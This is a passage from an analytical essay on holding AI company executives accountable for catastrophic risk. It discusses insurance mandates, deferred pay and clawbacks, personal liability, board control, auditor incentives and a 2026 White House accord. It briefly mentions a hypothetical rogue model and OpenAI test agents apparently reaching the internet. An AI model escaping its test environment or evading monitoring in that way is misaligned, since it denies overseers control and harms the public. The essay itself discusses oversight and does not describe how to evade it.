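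Cristian Trout makes the most detailed case for using insurance to reduce harm in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has a stake in the answer, though he states that his employer didn't fund the research. He accepts that insurance can make people careless, because somebody else pays for their accidents. Insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's inspections, safety rules and prices outweigh that effect, and Trout thinks this is most likely for rare catastrophes.

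One of his reasons, drawn from the sociologist John Downer, is that managers hold a job for only a few years and have to satisfy investors every quarter, so it is difficult to make them answer for accidents that may not happen for decades. If an insurance premium rises when a company cuts corners, some of the cost of those distant accidents appears in this year's accounts. Trout also expects the boldest AI company to be the one that most underestimates the risk, much as in the unilateralist's curse. Insurers are used to this kind of mistake, because the insurer who offers the lowest price is often the one who has misjudged the danger. He admits that insurers can be short-sighted too, since an underwriter may sell cheap policies now and leave the losses to a successor.

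Existing policies almost certainly exclude the relevant disasters, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout warns that a badly designed insurance requirement would change little. If many AI businesses had to buy about $100 million of general cover, the largest would use "captives", subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and nobody independent would check anything. He would instead require a few frontier companies to buy at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes from an outside insurer. His conversations with insurers suggest that they would charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover and would probably refuse to cover more than $500 million. So he wants AI companies to form a mutual, an insurer they own jointly. If they refused, the government would force insurance companies to pool the risk.

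The insurance premium alone would do little to restrain a founder. Even at a 10% premium, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue based on its latest quarter. Dario Amodei owns a little under 2% of the company, so his share would be less than $4 million. The useful part of the plan is the insurer's power to inspect the company and refuse to cover it.

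American nuclear power is Trout's main evidence that this can work. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up an institute to inspect one another, and later linked it to a mutual insurer. Operators must join the institute to buy the mutual's insurance, and inspections affect the price. The institute once passed damaging information about a plant owner to the federal regulator. This led to the dismissal of the company's chief executive and chief operating officer, a more personal penalty than any AI executive has faced.

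But the plants already had liability insurance when the Three Mile Island accident happened. Since 1975, operators had also been jointly liable for one another's largest accidents, but they had to pay only after an accident, and this hadn't led them to police themselves. Trout concludes that companies respond more to a bill that arrives before the accident. That may be right, but the operators had also just seen what an accident could do to their whole industry, and the institute had the backing of a regulator that could revoke licences.

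None of this covers extinction, which Trout calls obviously uninsurable. He hopes that work to prevent smaller catastrophes will also make extinction less likely, and Weil makes the same assumption.

### Pay that arrives late or goes back

Deferring pay reduces the gain an executive can expect from a risky strategy. In the earlier bank example, an executive took out an extra $30 million a year from a strategy that had a 10% yearly chance of wiping out $200 million of his shares. Suppose he has to wait seven years for each payment and gets nothing if the bank fails first. His chance of collecting each payment is only 48%, so it is worth about $14 million on average. That is less than his expected loss of $20 million, so he should give up the strategy.

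Deferring pay would discourage some risk-taking even when the risk is extinction, because people can't enjoy money before a disaster if they haven't received it yet. It would affect Anthropic's staff more than its founders. Amodei has already received his $280 million, and founders can often borrow against the shares they keep. Control and fame also come immediately and can't be deferred.

A clawback takes back pay that an executive has already received. Wells Fargo cancelled or recovered about $69 million from its chief executive, John Stumpf, after staff opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Since late 2023, American stock exchanges have required every listed company to recover executives' bonuses when it has to correct its financial statements and the bonuses prove to have been too high. The rule now applies to Anthropic, but a rogue model wouldn't trigger it unless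 the model also caused errors in those statements, and the rule doesn't cover a founder's original shares.

A narrow clawback can also shift bad behaviour to forms it doesn't cover. Lilian Chan and her colleagues (2015) studied American companies that adopted clawbacks voluntarily. Managers manipulated their accounts less, but did more to improve their results in other ways, such as cutting research. If an AI company took back bonuses after every reported incident, its staff might report fewer of them.

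The best evidence that personal liability restrains people comes from New England banks in the 1860s and 1870s. Bankers could lose their own property if their bank failed. New marriage laws protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, so a banker who married after the change had less to lose than one who had married before it. Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran (2021) found that banks whose managers had this protection borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more money in the depression that began in 1873. The effect was largest where the wives were rich. Bankers didn't choose when the laws passed, so it is hard to attribute the result to reckless men seeking out protection. But the study covers losses that a banker would live to suffer, so it is much better evidence that liability would deter people from risking a cyberattack than from risking extinction.

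### Putting a name next to each danger

Britain tried a different form of personal responsibility after its own banking crisis. Since March 2016, every senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of his responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in his area and he didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it, regulators can fine him or ban him from the industry. A senior manager whose reckless decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years.

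In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms said the regime had improved behaviour. They were answering their own regulator, so the figure is weak evidence. Penalties have also been rare and small. Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, paid £642,430 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, paid £81,620 in 2023 over a computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts. No large British bank has collapsed since 2016, but the stricter capital rules of the same period could explain that just as well.

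The rule is still attractive for AI because it changes what an executive knows as well as what he might lose. Under it, someone at OpenAI would have had to sign a document accepting responsibility for keeping test agents off the internet, which would have given him a strong reason to check that they were before July 2026.

No AI law in force in the United States or Europe seems to penalize executives personally. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation, but the company pays it, and Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines on developers of general-purpose models, up to 3% of worldwide turnover, but it doesn't single out their executives either. China comes closer, because its Cybersecurity Law lets regulators fine the managers directly responsible for a security failure.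 That law has mentioned AI since January 2026, though it is mostly about networks.

Older laws apply to AI executives indirectly. People who sign a share prospectus can be personally liable to investors if it is misleading, so Amodei could be liable if Anthropic described its risks dishonestly. Victims of a catastrophe would get nothing from such a case unless they owned shares. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, shareholders can also sue directors and officers for failing to monitor a company's most important risks. After two crashes killed 346 people, Boeing's directors settled such a case in 2021 for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing.

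### Who can remove whom

A company's board normally appoints and dismisses its chief executive, so the power to stop him depends on who chooses the board.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could overrule those people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation appoints all of them and can replace them at any time | The Foundation's own directors, who choose their successors |
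| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing |
| Meta | Shareholders, with a majority of votes held by Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody without Zuckerberg's agreement |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | Shareholders, with Elon Musk in control of the vote | Nobody without Musk's agreement |

OpenAI has the strongest formal check. Under the terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted in October 2025, a safety committee of the Foundation can halt the release of a model. On safety questions, the company's directors must consider OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' returns. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the arrangement began, so they would be overseeing themselves. The board crisis of 2023 also showed that directors with the legal right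 to dismiss Sam Altman couldn't keep him out when the staff opposed his dismissal.

Anthropic's trustees have no financial interest in the company, which the lawsuit experiment described earlier suggests should help them judge evidence more fairly. But they choose directors and don't make decisions about models. Nobody knows whether the directors they elected would dismiss Amodei over a danger he denied, or what the founders would do if they did.

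No such contest could happen at Meta or SpaceX. If a director said a model was too dangerous, the founder could vote him off the board at the next annual meeting.

Taking control away from founders wouldn't necessarily make the companies safer. A founder whom nobody can fire is free to slow down even if investors object, and giving ordinary shareholders more power could replace the founder's appetite for risk with stronger pressure for growth. The better argument for bodies like the Foundation and the trust is that their members have neither the founder's ambitions nor the investors' shares. The most worthwhile reforms would therefore make these bodies more independent and harder to overrule.

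### Auditors, evaluators and whistleblowers

Directors can use their power only if somebody tells them the truth. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger to the public, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous channel for reports. Its main protections cover people whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming might not qualify. The law reduces what an employee loses by speaking up but doesn't reward her for it. Under American securities law, people who report a fraud receive 10% to 30% of the penalty when it exceeds $1 million.

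New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Its main duties take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes beyond disclosure and requires safety audits. In October 2026 California passed laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which Congress was considering in December 2026, would add independent evaluation at the federal level.

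An auditor's usefulness depends on how she is paid. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, but paying auditors only when they find something can be just as bad. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private regulators to check AI companies. Each regulator decides whether to buy good detection tools, and the companies see that decision before choosing how safe to be.

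Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays a regulator unless it discovers that the regulator missed something it should have caught. A bounty for catching unsafe companies can discourage regulators from buying good tools. Suppose the tools cost 1 and the bounty is 2. If the tools deter every company from cutting corners, the regulator catches nobody and loses 1. It does better to stop buying tools, and the companies go back to cutting corners. Under vigilant incentives with a payment of 2, a regulator that buys the tools keeps 1, while one that doesn't risks getting nothing. The scheme works only if the government monitors AI companies well enough to notice what regulators missed, and Bova and colleagues warn that overly generous payments could slow down companies that pose little danger.

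The effect of an audit also depends on what auditors check. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that detailed rules for frontier AI would soon be out of date and would encourage box-ticking. It recommends starting with broad principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how companies apply them, and writing more specific rules as knowledge improves. This gives a lot of discretion to regulators who, the paper acknowledges, have limited expertise and access to information.

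Embedded evaluators, such as those Anthropic has begun to let in, can see more than an auditor who visits once a year. But they only provide information. If an evaluator thinks a model is dangerous and the chief executive disagrees, the evaluator can't stop the release unless the law or the board grants that power.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, signed a one-page agreement that covers several of these checks. The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor would check both, and an independent committee of each company's board would oversee the results.

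The agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Baker Botts says the board committee would enforce repairs, whereas another law firm, Crowell & Moring, says it would oversee the work and receive reports. The committee would have some power to decide if it could order repairs, but not if it only read reports.

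On December 3, the companies met government officials and agreed to hire an auditor and form the internal team by December 31, and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It was too early to tell whether the companies would meet these deadlines.

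Even if they do, the accord barely changes what the founders stand to gain or lose. At Meta and SpaceX, the independent committee would consist of directors who need the founder's votes to keep their seats. The accord might still gain some legal force by accident. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public, was already investigating several AI companies, and it could use a broken public promise about safety as evidence in a deception case. Baker Botts reports that a government task force was also considering how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies.

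### What these remedies could make worse

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as a "moat" against competitors. Anthropic could easily pay a $200 million insurance bill that would ruin a start-up with a clever new method. Lawmakers can exempt small developers, but then a small company with a dangerous model is exempt too. California, for example, reserves its strictest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million a year.

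Trout argues that banning captives would help smaller companies, because otherwise the largest ones would insure themselves through captives and leave the rest unable to find cover. A weakness of the mutual he prefers is that the leading companies would own it and help decide who got insurance. Trout also warns that if courts kept asking only whether a company had met industry standards, a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping those standards low. The leading companies already face antitrust lawsuits for allegedly coordinating to slow AI development. A compulsory mutual could protect them from such suits when they agree on safety, but the government would need to supervise it closely.

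Strict rules in one place can also push work to another. California can regulate any company that does business there, so it has some power over developers who move their offices to Texas, but it has little power over a model that people download from abroad. Governments sometimes loosen their rules in response. In October 2025 British regulators roughly halved the time that the most senior bankers have to wait for their bonuses, to four years, partly to keep London competitive. Governments will probably loosen pay rules to attract AI companies too.

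The rivalry between the United States and China is the hardest problem. An American court can't make a Chinese developer pay for a near miss in Shanghai, and insurers can't restrain an army by refusing to cover it. Rules that slowed only American companies would strengthen the argument that somebody worse will build the technology first. That argument is a better objection to long delays than to audits, protecting whistleblowers or making named managers responsible, none of which has to slow a careful company much.

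National rivalry can weaken liability at home as well. Trout notes that governments increasingly treat AI companies as vital to the economy and national security, which makes it harder to refuse those companies help after a disaster. A founder who expects the government to rescue his company has less reason to fear court-ordered damages.
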